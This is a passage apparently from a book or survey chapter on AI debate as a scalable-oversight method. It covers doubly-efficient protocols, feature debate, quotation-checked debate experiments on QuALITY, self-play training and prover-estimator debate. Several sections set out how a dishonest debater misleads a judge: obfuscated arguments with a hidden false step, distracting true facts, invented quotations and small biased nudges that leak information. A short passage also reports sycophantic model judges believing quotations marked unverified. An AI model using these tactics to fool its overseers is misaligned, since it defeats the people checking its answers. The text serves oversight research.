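The assumption about the debaters is also a problem, because an honest debater may need an infeasible amount of computation to defend the truth. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ exactly takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed protocols in which the honest side does only a little more work than solving the problem would take, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The protocols are called "doubly efficient" because they limit the honest side's work and the judge does far less work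 than either side.

The simplest of these protocols has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of a computation that she says leads to the answer "yes".
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier steps that it uses.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If it is right, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

Some steps are arithmetic. Others need human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous, and for these the judge asks a person. The number of questions that she puts to people is a constant, so it does not grow with the length of the computation. (This version relies on cross-examination, which here means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't communicate.)

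In the mathematics, the person is an "oracle", a black box that answers questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle stand for search results, sensor readings and the output of other software. A debater can predict the oracle's answer and lie about it, but the judge can ask the oracle the disputed question herself. Facts about the world enter the debate through the oracle, so the guarantee depends on how accurate its answers are. In the covered coin example, the oracle would have to be able to look under the cup.

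People disagree, so a second version of the protocol treats each human answer as random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One step is to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. When Alice excludes a study, she has to estimate what share of people would agree that it is flawed, say three in four. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate, and Bob wins if it isn't.

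The number of people the judge must ask depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *K*. If each estimate along the way is off by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer can be off by at most *K* times that amount. *K* is low for an average over many answers, but very high for whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, because changing a single answer reverses the result. The judge needs a number of samples proportional to *K*². The honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can widen that margin.

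The number of human answers needed is proportional to *K*², but the constant is large. The published protocol requires 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. Even when *K* is 1, that is about 20 million human answers to settle one objection. Constants in proofs like this one are often far larger than necessary, and the authors' machine-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. Still, the result shows how the number of answers grows with *K*, not that collecting that many is practical.

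The theorem also requires that a person with enough time could have checked Alice's whole argument, and that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions. The theorem does not cover problems that have no argument short enough to check. Obfuscated arguments are a danger in those cases, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to remove that danger with a different protocol.

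### Reading twenty bits of a million

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge has to read, whether they come from the debate or from the material under dispute. For a question about *n* bits of material, debate can settle essentially the problems in PSPACE while she reads a number of bits proportional to log *n*. The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows a judge tailored to each length of question. For a million bits of material, they put the number she reads at around 20.

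The method resembles the three-step protocol above. It treats the computation as a circuit of two-input logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the address of one he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. This takes log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a circuit with *s* gates, which is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. The figure of 20 is therefore a little low for complicated questions, but 43 bits is still very little for a judge to read.

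The judge must read at least roughly log₂ *n* bits if every bit of the material could affect the answer. The main step in the proof is similar to the coin derivation. Suppose two versions of the material differ in one bit and have opposite right answers. Alice argues as she honestly would if the first version were real, Bob argues as he honestly would if the second were, and each replies to the other. The resulting exchange could have arisen from either version. A judge who doesn't read the differing bit will therefore give the same verdict on both versions, and one of those verdicts will be wrong.

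Every bit that could matter must therefore be open to inspection, even though the judge will look at very few. If she could see only 20 bits that Alice had picked beforehand, the guarantee would fail, because Alice could lie about all the others. In the lathe case, this would be like letting the factory choose the only page of its warehouse log that the court could see.

A guarantee about the verdict doesn't cover the judge's other beliefs. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examine the version of the doubly-efficient protocol with random answers. In their example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. In their model, the debater nudges each probability estimate by an amount too small for the opponent to challenge successfully. This barely changes the debater's chance of winning,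 but the information about the other matter builds up in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest letting the opponent challenge a consistent bias across many rounds, which would catch smaller nudges but give the judge more to check.

### True facts, chosen by rivals

The protocols so far let a debater make a claim about the whole question and then defend it piece by piece. Kovařík and Carey studied a more limited game, in which the debaters only reveal facts. In this "feature debate", the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a quantity that depends on them. Each debater gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

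The debaters reveal only true information. The model leaves out lies about features because the judge can test one feature, so a debater who lied about one would lose as soon as the opponent pointed it out. The judge draws the correct statistical conclusion from the features she sees, except that she ignores that they were chosen by debaters with a stake in the outcome.

If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the debate leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on even one more, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

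In an *unfair* question, one side needs much more evidence than the other. Suppose a factory has ten valves, all sound, and the judge initially thinks each is as likely to be faulty as not. Alice says that all ten are sound, and each debater may reveal five facts. Alice shows five sound valves, and Bob reveals nothing about the valves. The judge now puts the chance that the other five are all sound at 1 in 32, so Bob wins. The judge had enough evidence but ignored what Bob left out. A judge who reasoned like Glazer and Rubinstein's listener would see that Bob could have won by showing a single faulty valve, and that he would surely have done so if there were one.

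In an *unstable* debate, the last fact revealed can change the verdict. If the question is whether the number of faulty valves is odd or even, the judge considers both answers equally likely until she has seen every valve. If she instead starts out believing that faults are rare, she is confident after each revelation that there are no more to come, and she changes her mind every time another appears. She can't infer anything from Bob's silence, because no single valve determines the answer. With a million valves, one debater would have to reveal them all. But if Alice could say whether each half of the valves contained an odd or even number of faults, Bob could pick the half she was lying about, and 20 halvings would bring them to a single valve. Kovařík and Carey suggest adding high-level claims of this kind, which the judge would hold the debaters to.

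*Distracting* evidence wastes the honest side's turns. Bob reveals that an alarm went off at the factory last night, which is true and looks terrible. Alice has to use a turn to reveal that it was a drill. If Bob has enough such facts, or if each takes several turns to explain, the debate ends before Alice gets to the valves.

Feature debate works better when each relevant fact matters less than the one before. In one version, each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature has half the weight of the previous one. After 25 rounds, the error is at most 1/32 of its possible range.

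Kovařík and Carey also suggest swapping the order in which the debaters speak, which can reveal a problem even when the right answer is unknown. If the swap changes the debaters' scores by much, the debate is probably far from the truth. Passing this test proves little, though, because order makes no difference when each fact is an independent piece of evidence, even if the judge is badly wrong. Suppose Alice has a hundred weak facts in her favour, each worth one unit of evidence, and Bob has three strong ones worth five units each. Together, the facts favour Alice by 85 units. But if each debater may reveal only three, the judge sees 15 units for Bob and 3 for Alice, whoever goes first.

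## Do quotations checked against a source work as exhibits?

Debaters who reveal only true facts can still mislead a judge, because they choose which facts she sees. Experiments can measure how often they succeed. In an early one, the digit game of Irving and colleagues, each debater names a digit and then can only reveal true pixels of a picture hidden from the judge.

### Six pixels and a committed lie

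The researchers trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognize handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen inked pixels, and didn't change it once the debates began. Training it during the game would have required the right answers, and debate is meant for cases where nobody has them. A search program played both debaters. It could query the judge as it tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so both sides played close to their best.

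The researchers tried two sets of rules. Under one, the liar commits to a false digit before anybody reveals a pixel, and the judge compares only the two digits that the debaters have named. Under the other, the liar commits to nothing and wins if the judge ends up preferring any of the nine wrong digits. The judge's accuracy was as follows:

| Pixels revealed | Picked at random | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
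|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment accounts for about half of the improvement with six pixels and more than two-thirds of it with four. It helps because the honest debater knows which false digit to rule out. If the picture shows a 4 and the liar has committed to a 9, the honest debater can choose every pixel from places where a 4 and a 9 differ. Without commitment, the revealed pixels must leave 4 ahead of all nine other digits at once. The liar can still choose whichever lie works best, since the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the picture as a win for the liar if the liar won any of them.

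Who went first also mattered. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when the liar went first but only 51.0% when the honest debater went first, which is barely better than the judge did with random pixels. Commitment cut the difference between the two orders to about three percentage points.

### What the quotation tool checks

In debates about stories, verified quotes take the place of revealed pixels. Khan and colleagues told their debaters to put tags around any words they quoted from the story. The software removed punctuation and capitalization from both the quotation and the story, then searched the story for the quotation as one unbroken string. It did not check untagged quotations, which counted as unverified. Khan and colleagues also told debaters that repeating a quotation would bring no advantage, and that they should point out when an opponent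 had offered no quotations.

This check authenticates quotations only in a narrow sense, slightly narrower than it appears, because the software ignores punctuation. A debater could turn a character's question ("The ship is safe?") into a statement and still pass. The label also doesn't show who is speaking or when in the story. Michael and colleagues partly addressed this by listing the quotations beside the debate in story order, so their judges could at least tell which event came first.

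Even when a quotation is accurate, the judge must still decide what it proves. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a sample debate about why a family in a science fiction story is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonize new planets, and quotes a woman who looks forward to having as many babies as they like. The other says they are out to make money, and quotes a grandfather who boasts of his hundred million dollars. The software verified both quotations, but neither gives a reason for the trip, and each debater accuses the other of misreading them. As with the FBI's hair comparisons, both sides accept the exhibit but dispute what it shows.

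### Judges who could skim the story

Most experiments with quotations use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading comprehension questions about long texts, many of them old science fiction stories. Researchers usually keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. They also favour questions that readers get right with unlimited time but tend to get wrong in under a minute.

The first results were discouraging for debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one answer or the other. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, whether or not it was right.

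The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the whole story. Sometimes they got the story alone, sometimes with extracts from both sides, and sometimes with both the extracts and the arguments. They could click on an extract to read the lines around it in the story, which is more than the later quotation tools allowed.

Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the extracts. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit. Judges who said in a survey afterwards that they had read the extracts were more accurate than those who had not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments.

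One possible explanation was that the two sides had written their arguments separately, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in either. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore hired writers to produce counter-arguments, with further extracts to support them. This time the researchers picked 16 judges from a group of 32 for their accuracy and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement.

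The judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly when they saw only the extracts and the story, and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. They could decline to answer. When the researchers changed the pay so that answering was worthwhile only for a judge who was at least 75% sure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but an experiment with so few judges could easily miss a small effect.

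Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate was not a helpful format for this task. But extracts from the story, which served as exhibits, did help in the first experiment, while the persuasive prose around them added nothing. Some of that help may just have been saved time, because an extract showed a hurried judge where to look. The typical judge finished in 54 seconds with extracts and 69 seconds without them.

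### Judges who could not see the story

Michael and colleagues suspected that Parrish's judges had learned more from skimming the story than from the debaters. They also thought that a debater who expects at most one reply has less reason to avoid lies than one who may have to keep defending them. So they took the story away from the judge and let the debate run for as long as the judge wanted.

Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and people took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, could put questions to the debaters, and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

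log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that she finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds she asked for. An undecided judge who stops at once scores −1. One who is 90% sure of the right answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.25, but if she is 90% sure of the wrong one she scores about −3.4. The rule rewards judges for admitting doubt and for not reading more than they need.

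Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed less of the story (3.5% against 5.8%). The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. On average, consultancy judges would have scored better by declaring themselves undecided at the start.

The gap between 84% and 74% is based on 154 debates and 96 consultancies and is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The researchers also introduced consultancy partway through the project, so the two groups had somewhat different participants. The result is encouraging but not strong enough to rely on alone.

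It also seems to have depended on good debaters. When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, no real difference. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful passages. Its debates contained about a third as much new quoted text per round as the human debates, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared in the same debate.

Khan and colleagues got much better performances out of GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of the model. Whenever a debater had to speak, it wrote 16 drafts. The quotation software labelled the quotations in each, and then another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the draft most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and the researchers limited both debates and consultancies to 900 words in total. These were the results, with those of Michael and colleagues for comparison:

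| Study | Debaters | Judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An unaided judge, which saw only the question and the two answers, was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The stories are old and freely available online, so the model might have read them in training, but this score suggests that it couldn't use any memory of them. When given the whole story, the same model was right 92.5% of the time. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the two scores.

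The human judges appear to have treated the quotations much as jurors are supposed to treat exhibits. Of the 16 who answered a survey partway through the project, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. Their mistakes fit that account. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotation. A single mistake could have several causes. Similarly, Michael and colleagues had found that the honest debater failed to make good use of the story in 46% of their judges' mistakes.

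If poor choice of evidence is the main problem, more skilful debaters should help, and in Khan's experiments they did. The researchers ran a tournament among 20 versions of four language models. When two copies of the same version argued against each other, judges reached the right answer more often if that version was more persuasive. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate.

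The stronger debaters also used more verified quotations, chose longer ones and made up fewer quotations. The tool may partly explain this, because the copy of the model that selected the drafts could see the labels and was probably less likely to choose a draft with an invented quotation. Without the labels, it might have favoured the draft with the most convincing invented passage.

### Quotations without arguments

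None of these comparisons separates the quotations from what debaters say about them, but a further experiment by Khan and colleagues does. It used GPT-4-Turbo as debater, consultant and judge, and tested three versions: arguments with no quotation tool, quotations with no arguments, and the usual mixture of the two.

The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, as the example of the unrevealed coin would suggest. More surprisingly, it was most accurate with quotations alone, by a wide margin over the usual mixture of the two. The same order held in consultancy. Khan and colleagues think this is because prose of any kind helps the side with the wrong answer. That side may find few passages in its favour, but it can always give a favourable reading of a neutral or even damaging one.

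This agrees with Parrish's experiments, in which judges did at least as well with extracts alone as with extracts and arguments. Courts tell jurors that what lawyers say is not evidence but still let lawyers argue, whereas this judge would have done better without the arguments.

This result may not generalise. The judge was a single model, and Khan and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with people. They had also found that model judges favour longer arguments even when those are worse, so such a judge has more to gain than most from seeing only the quotations. A quotation without an argument also works only if its relevance is obvious. In 14% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the right answer depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text, so nobody could have quoted it. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such debates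 more natural to read.

Because arguments alone did poorly, the researchers limit their conclusions to debates in which the debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right, and a judge who had never seen the original could not tell. They add that quotation may be harder in other fields. The stories ran to about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), whereas a scientific question may depend on a whole literature. A strong model may also know things from its training that it cannot trace to any passage.

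### More quotations, worse verdicts

A judge who sees more verified quotations isn't always more accurate, so quotations can't work simply by giving her reliable information. Michael and colleagues' human consultants quoted an average of 402 new characters from the story per round, compared with 362 for the two opposing debaters together. Consultancies also ran for longer, so a judge saw roughly 1,600 characters of the story in a typical consultancy and about 970 in a typical debate. Yet judges were less accurate in the consultancies.

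Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quoted so much because judges had no other reason to believe them. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility whenever the opponent fails to refute it, even if no quotation supports it. A consultant's claims never gain credibility this way, so the consultant has to keep producing evidence.

That explains why consultants quoted more, but accuracy probably fell for a simpler reason. The consultant alone chose all 1,600 characters to support one answer, which was wrong half the time, and nobody supplied the passages the consultant left out. Similarly, when a consultant produced no contrary evidence, Khan and colleagues' judges could not tell whether there was none or the consultant was hiding it, and asking usually didn't help. This was a factor in 74% of the consultancies they got wrong.

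The consultants in the first of these experiments were people, so that result will not go out of date as models improve. GPT-4 also quoted more as a consultant than in debate, but its judges were about equally accurate in both settings. This may not hold for newer models that are better at lying.

The results with human consultants suggest that a verified quotation is much more useful when an opponent has read the same source, as both debaters have in these experiments.

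### Believing a quotation marked as false

The label can protect a judge only if the judge acts on it. Khan and colleagues report that their model judges sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked unverified, despite instructions not to. They rewrote the instructions to reduce the problem, but they give no figure for how often it happened. They list it as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is addressing them.

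A court keeps a rejected exhibit from the jury, so jurors don't have to try to ignore it. Khan's software left the rejected words in the transcript, so the judge had to discount them. The software could have deleted them, but a false quotation is useful to a judge who reacts to it properly, because it shows that the debater was willing to invent evidence. Michael and colleagues found that their human judges usually turned firmly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to.

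The model judges in Khan's study were GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral, all now obsolete. Newer models may follow such an instruction more reliably. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found a related weakness when it tested more recent models in 2026 on programming and logic problems, without a quotation tool. Two of the smaller judges, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, checked much less for themselves once a critic had commented on the answer. They repeated the critic's objection as if it were testimony instead of testing it, and debate did not improve their accuracy.

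### Debaters trained to win

The debaters in all the story experiments so far were either people or existing models with better prompts and a choice of drafts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes an attempt to train debaters on QuALITY, again with verified quotations and a judge who could not see the story.

The researchers first trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to imitate the debates that Michael's and Khan's teams had collected. They then used self-play, in which the model argues against copies of itself. For a given question and side, the model wrote alternative speeches. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. Training made the model more likely to produce speeches like the one with the higher reward.

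The method is a variant of direct preference optimization, which ordinarily records only which of two speeches did better. Here the researchers also used the size of the difference. If two speeches have rewards *r*₀ and *r*₁, the training target for preferring the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(*r*₀ − *r*₁))),

where γ is a constant that the researchers choose. Suppose γ is 5. A speech that leaves the judge 80% confident should then beat one that leaves it 60% confident with probability 0.73. If the second speech had left the judge 79% confident, the target would be only 0.51, and the model would learn little from the comparison.

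The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on the verdicts of human judges in the two earlier studies. Before that training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants are right only half the time. This judge's opinion determined the reward during self-play, so the debaters didn't need to know which answers were correct.

Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not produced a significant improvement. Consultants also learned to persuade the judge more often, but the judge did not become more accurate. Khan and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they selected persuasive drafts. It matters more here because debate is intended for use in training.

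The experiment also tested how much refutation adds. Double consultancy, which gives the judge a case for each answer but no replies, closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. A large part of debate's advantage seems to come from showing the judge both sides' passages, and less from the replies. But with double consultancy, the judge did not become more accurate as the consultants grew more persuasive. Those consultants had trained to win without facing an opponent who might expose them, so the prospect of a reply may affect what a model learns to say even if the reply itself tells the judge little.

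*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that some of debate's gains on QuALITY come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking, since debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage herself. Finding the right thousand characters in a 28,000-character story is useful, and trial lawyers do a lot of this kind of work. But it helps more than usual on QuALITY, because the researchers kept only questions that careful readers could answer from the text, so there is nearly always something helpful to find. A judge who wants to know whether a proof is valid or a program has a bug may already have the whole proof or program in front of her, which leaves the debaters nothing to retrieve.

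## What happens when there is no source to quote?

Debaters with no source to quote can still point out mistakes in each other's reasoning or tell the judge things she doesn't know, but she has to decide whether to believe them. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with and without a hidden source, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks.

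### Nine tasks

In three of the tasks, the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and software verified the passages they quoted. The texts were QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles, and experts' explanations of the answers to very hard science questions. In five other tasks, the judge and debaters saw the same question and the same two answers. These questions covered mathematics, formal logic, hard science, general academic knowledge and popular misconceptions. The ninth task used questions about images that everyone could see.

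Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models served as judges. Each judge also answered the questions unaided, and debate compared with that as follows:

| Judge | Hidden text | Nothing hidden (five tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | A little better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

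All four models are now obsolete. The results in the middle two rows are the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debaters as capable as itself. Debate helped the middle two judges slightly or not at all when nothing was hidden. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions about images, and debate made no significant difference on those.

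Debate still beat consultancy when nothing was hidden, though consultancy is a weak baseline. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so training a model this way would risk rewarding the mistakes it already makes. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected right ones somewhat more often.

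The experiment can't show that the quotation tool caused the difference between the two columns, because adding a hidden text both gives the debaters something to quote and leaves the judge knowing less. A judge that has not read the story can do little better than guess, so almost any honest information will help. A judge that can see a whole mathematics problem starts from a higher score and has less to gain.

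The hard science questions come closest to a controlled comparison, because Kenton and colleagues ran them both with and without the expert's explanation. But the explanation also tells the debaters why the right answer is right. To isolate the tool's effect, researchers would have to hide the same text in both conditions and switch the tool off in one. Khan and colleagues did this with a single model, which judged worst without the tool.

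More evidence would not have prevented most of the mistakes that Kenton and colleagues examined. They read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about formal logic, where the question lists every premise. In 11 of these the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 were about popular misconceptions. Six of those mistakes came from an ambiguous question, and the judge needed verified information from outside the debate in only one case. This is a small sample from two tasks, but it suggests that a judge who can't follow a correct objection will often go wrong even with all the facts.

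### Physics problems

A judge might find an objection easier to follow if the rules forced the debaters to narrow their dispute. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI worked on this with human debaters in 2019. *Writeup* says that they tried questions about texts, with the judge seeing only limited quotations, but settled on problems from the book *Thinking Physics* because they wanted questions that depend on concepts the judge finds unfamiliar and confusing.

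In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. Does the water level fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts? It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the ice weighs the same after it melts. The team aimed for judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with intelligent and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or change the subject. The team therefore introduced a fixed structure:

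1. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. The debate moves to one contested objection, and the debaters support their positions on it with new claims.
4. They continue until they reach a set limit or run out of contested objections.
5. The judge decides who won the last round, and that decides the whole debate.

The judge then has to assess only a small claim. (Debaters could also question earlier copies of each other, to stop them from changing what their words meant.)

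Barnes and colleagues ran into trouble with a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, because videos showed clearly what happens but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why. They did not expect debate to work when a debater has only observations to offer, so they avoided such questions. In court, the video would probably be the best exhibit, because the jury could watch it and decide what happened without hearing why it happened.

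### A hundred steps, one of them wrong

Narrowing a dispute helps only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. Elizabeth Barnes ran into this problem when she played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing water has lower pressure. This seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go further. She was fairly sure that the argument was wrong, but couldn't find the flaw.

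In *Debate update*, a 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano report that a dishonest debater can often do this on purpose. As far as they could tell, it was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They called the result an obfuscated argument.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number *N* is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that *N* is not prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of *N* into a hundred ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor of *N*. Exactly one of these hundred claims is false, but neither debater knows which.

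If Bob has to name the false statement to win, he can only guess, and he will be right one time in a hundred. Alice wins the other 99 times, although both debaters know that she is wrong. Letting Bob win by insisting that there is a mistake somewhere would be no better, because he could then defeat any honest argument of the same length.

The judge can't easily tell the two situations apart by checking for herself. Suppose she can check a single step, and thinks at first that Alice's argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one mistake. If she checks *k* of the hundred steps at random and finds them all correct, the probability that the argument is sound becomes

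100 / (200 − *k*).

That figure is 50.3% after one check and 67% after 50. She needs 90 checks to reach 91%, and by then she has done nearly all the work the debate was supposed to save her.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime number example would fool a careful judge. Bob could explain that his test has a short proof, whereas Alice claims to have searched an enormous range. Judges got no such warning from the physics arguments, because each step looked like one an honest debater might take.

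They also give a recipe that works for any false conclusion, F. Alice picks a statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of them is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. (Logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.) Alice doesn't need to know which one is false. She can split each claim in a similar way, so that after seven rounds she has 128 claims, of which 127 are true.

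In these examples, the judge has the full record and can check any step, but the opposing debater doesn't know which step to check. In the cat-or-dog game, Bob sees the whole photograph, so he knows which pixel will expose Alice's lie. When Bob can't locate the lie, the possibility of a check no longer deters Alice.

For a short argument, the remedy is to write out and check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why that may not be enough. Reasoning that is short in an AI system's own terms may become impossibly long when the system spells it out in steps a person can judge. Narrowing a dispute was meant to avoid writing out all those steps.

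### Estimating where the mistake is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* offers a way to keep the narrowing by giving Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the mistake. Alice is the "prover" and Bob the "estimator", and in outline they proceed as follows:

1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob estimates the probability that it is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims.
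3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong. In the last round, if Bob gives probability *p* and Alice says it is too low, she gains 1 − *p* if the subclaim is true and loses *p* if it is false.

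In the hundred-step example, Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives every step a 99% chance of being right and the whole argument no chance at all. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. Ninety-nine times in a hundred she gains 0.01, and once she loses 0.99, so on average she gains

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

She could do better only if she knew more than Bob about where the mistake was. She also misses the reward given at the start for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, because she said the claim was true and he said it was false.

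The paper proves that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her to roughly this result without doing vastly more computation than she does. His computation grows in proportion to *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor 2^(3*q*) is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her claims into only a few parts at a time.

Bob can also use this strategy against a correct argument. Suppose all hundred steps are correct, and Bob again says that one of them is wrong but he doesn't know which. An honest Alice can pick any step and prove it, but that earns her only 0.01. The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. More exactly, suppose each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being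 wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, whatever pattern the errors follow.

For a hundred steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step is enough to overturn the conclusion. The paper contrasts this with a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If 40 out of 60 studies did, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. That is a doubt of one in four about each, so ρ is only 4.

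The toolmaker's case about the lathes was fairly stable in this sense. The jury could reject the delivery receipt and still have the scanner's log and the manager's email. A case that depends on every link in a long chain of inference is not stable, even if each link is strong.

Even moderate instability adds a lot of work for Bob. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the splitting. With ρ = 4 and a depth of three, this is 1/256. Bob's estimates have to be accurate enough to detect such a small reward, and his work grows with the square of the accuracy, here a factor of about 65,000. Splitting the hundred steps into halves seven times, with a ρ of only 2 at each split, gives the same figure because 2^8 is also 256. Checking all hundred steps would probably take less work.

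If a true claim has no stable argument, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one shouldn't win. Buhl and colleagues describe this as a limit on usefulness, because the protocol would return no answer. The limit could be serious, since Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim that comes up.

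An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which invalidated the main result. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the revised version from July 2026 uses the definition above.

### Knowledge without a document

These protocols all assume that a debater can break its reasons into steps. Khan and colleagues worried about knowledge that a strong model can't trace to any passage, and such knowledge may be no easier to trace to an argument. Barnes and Christiano distinguish step-by-step reasoning, which debate can check, from what a model learns by generalizing from data. A doctor who has seen thousands of rashes may recognize one at a glance without being able to say how. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can rightly be 90% confident about many questions, but can justify that confidence in steps a layperson can verify for far fewer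 of them.

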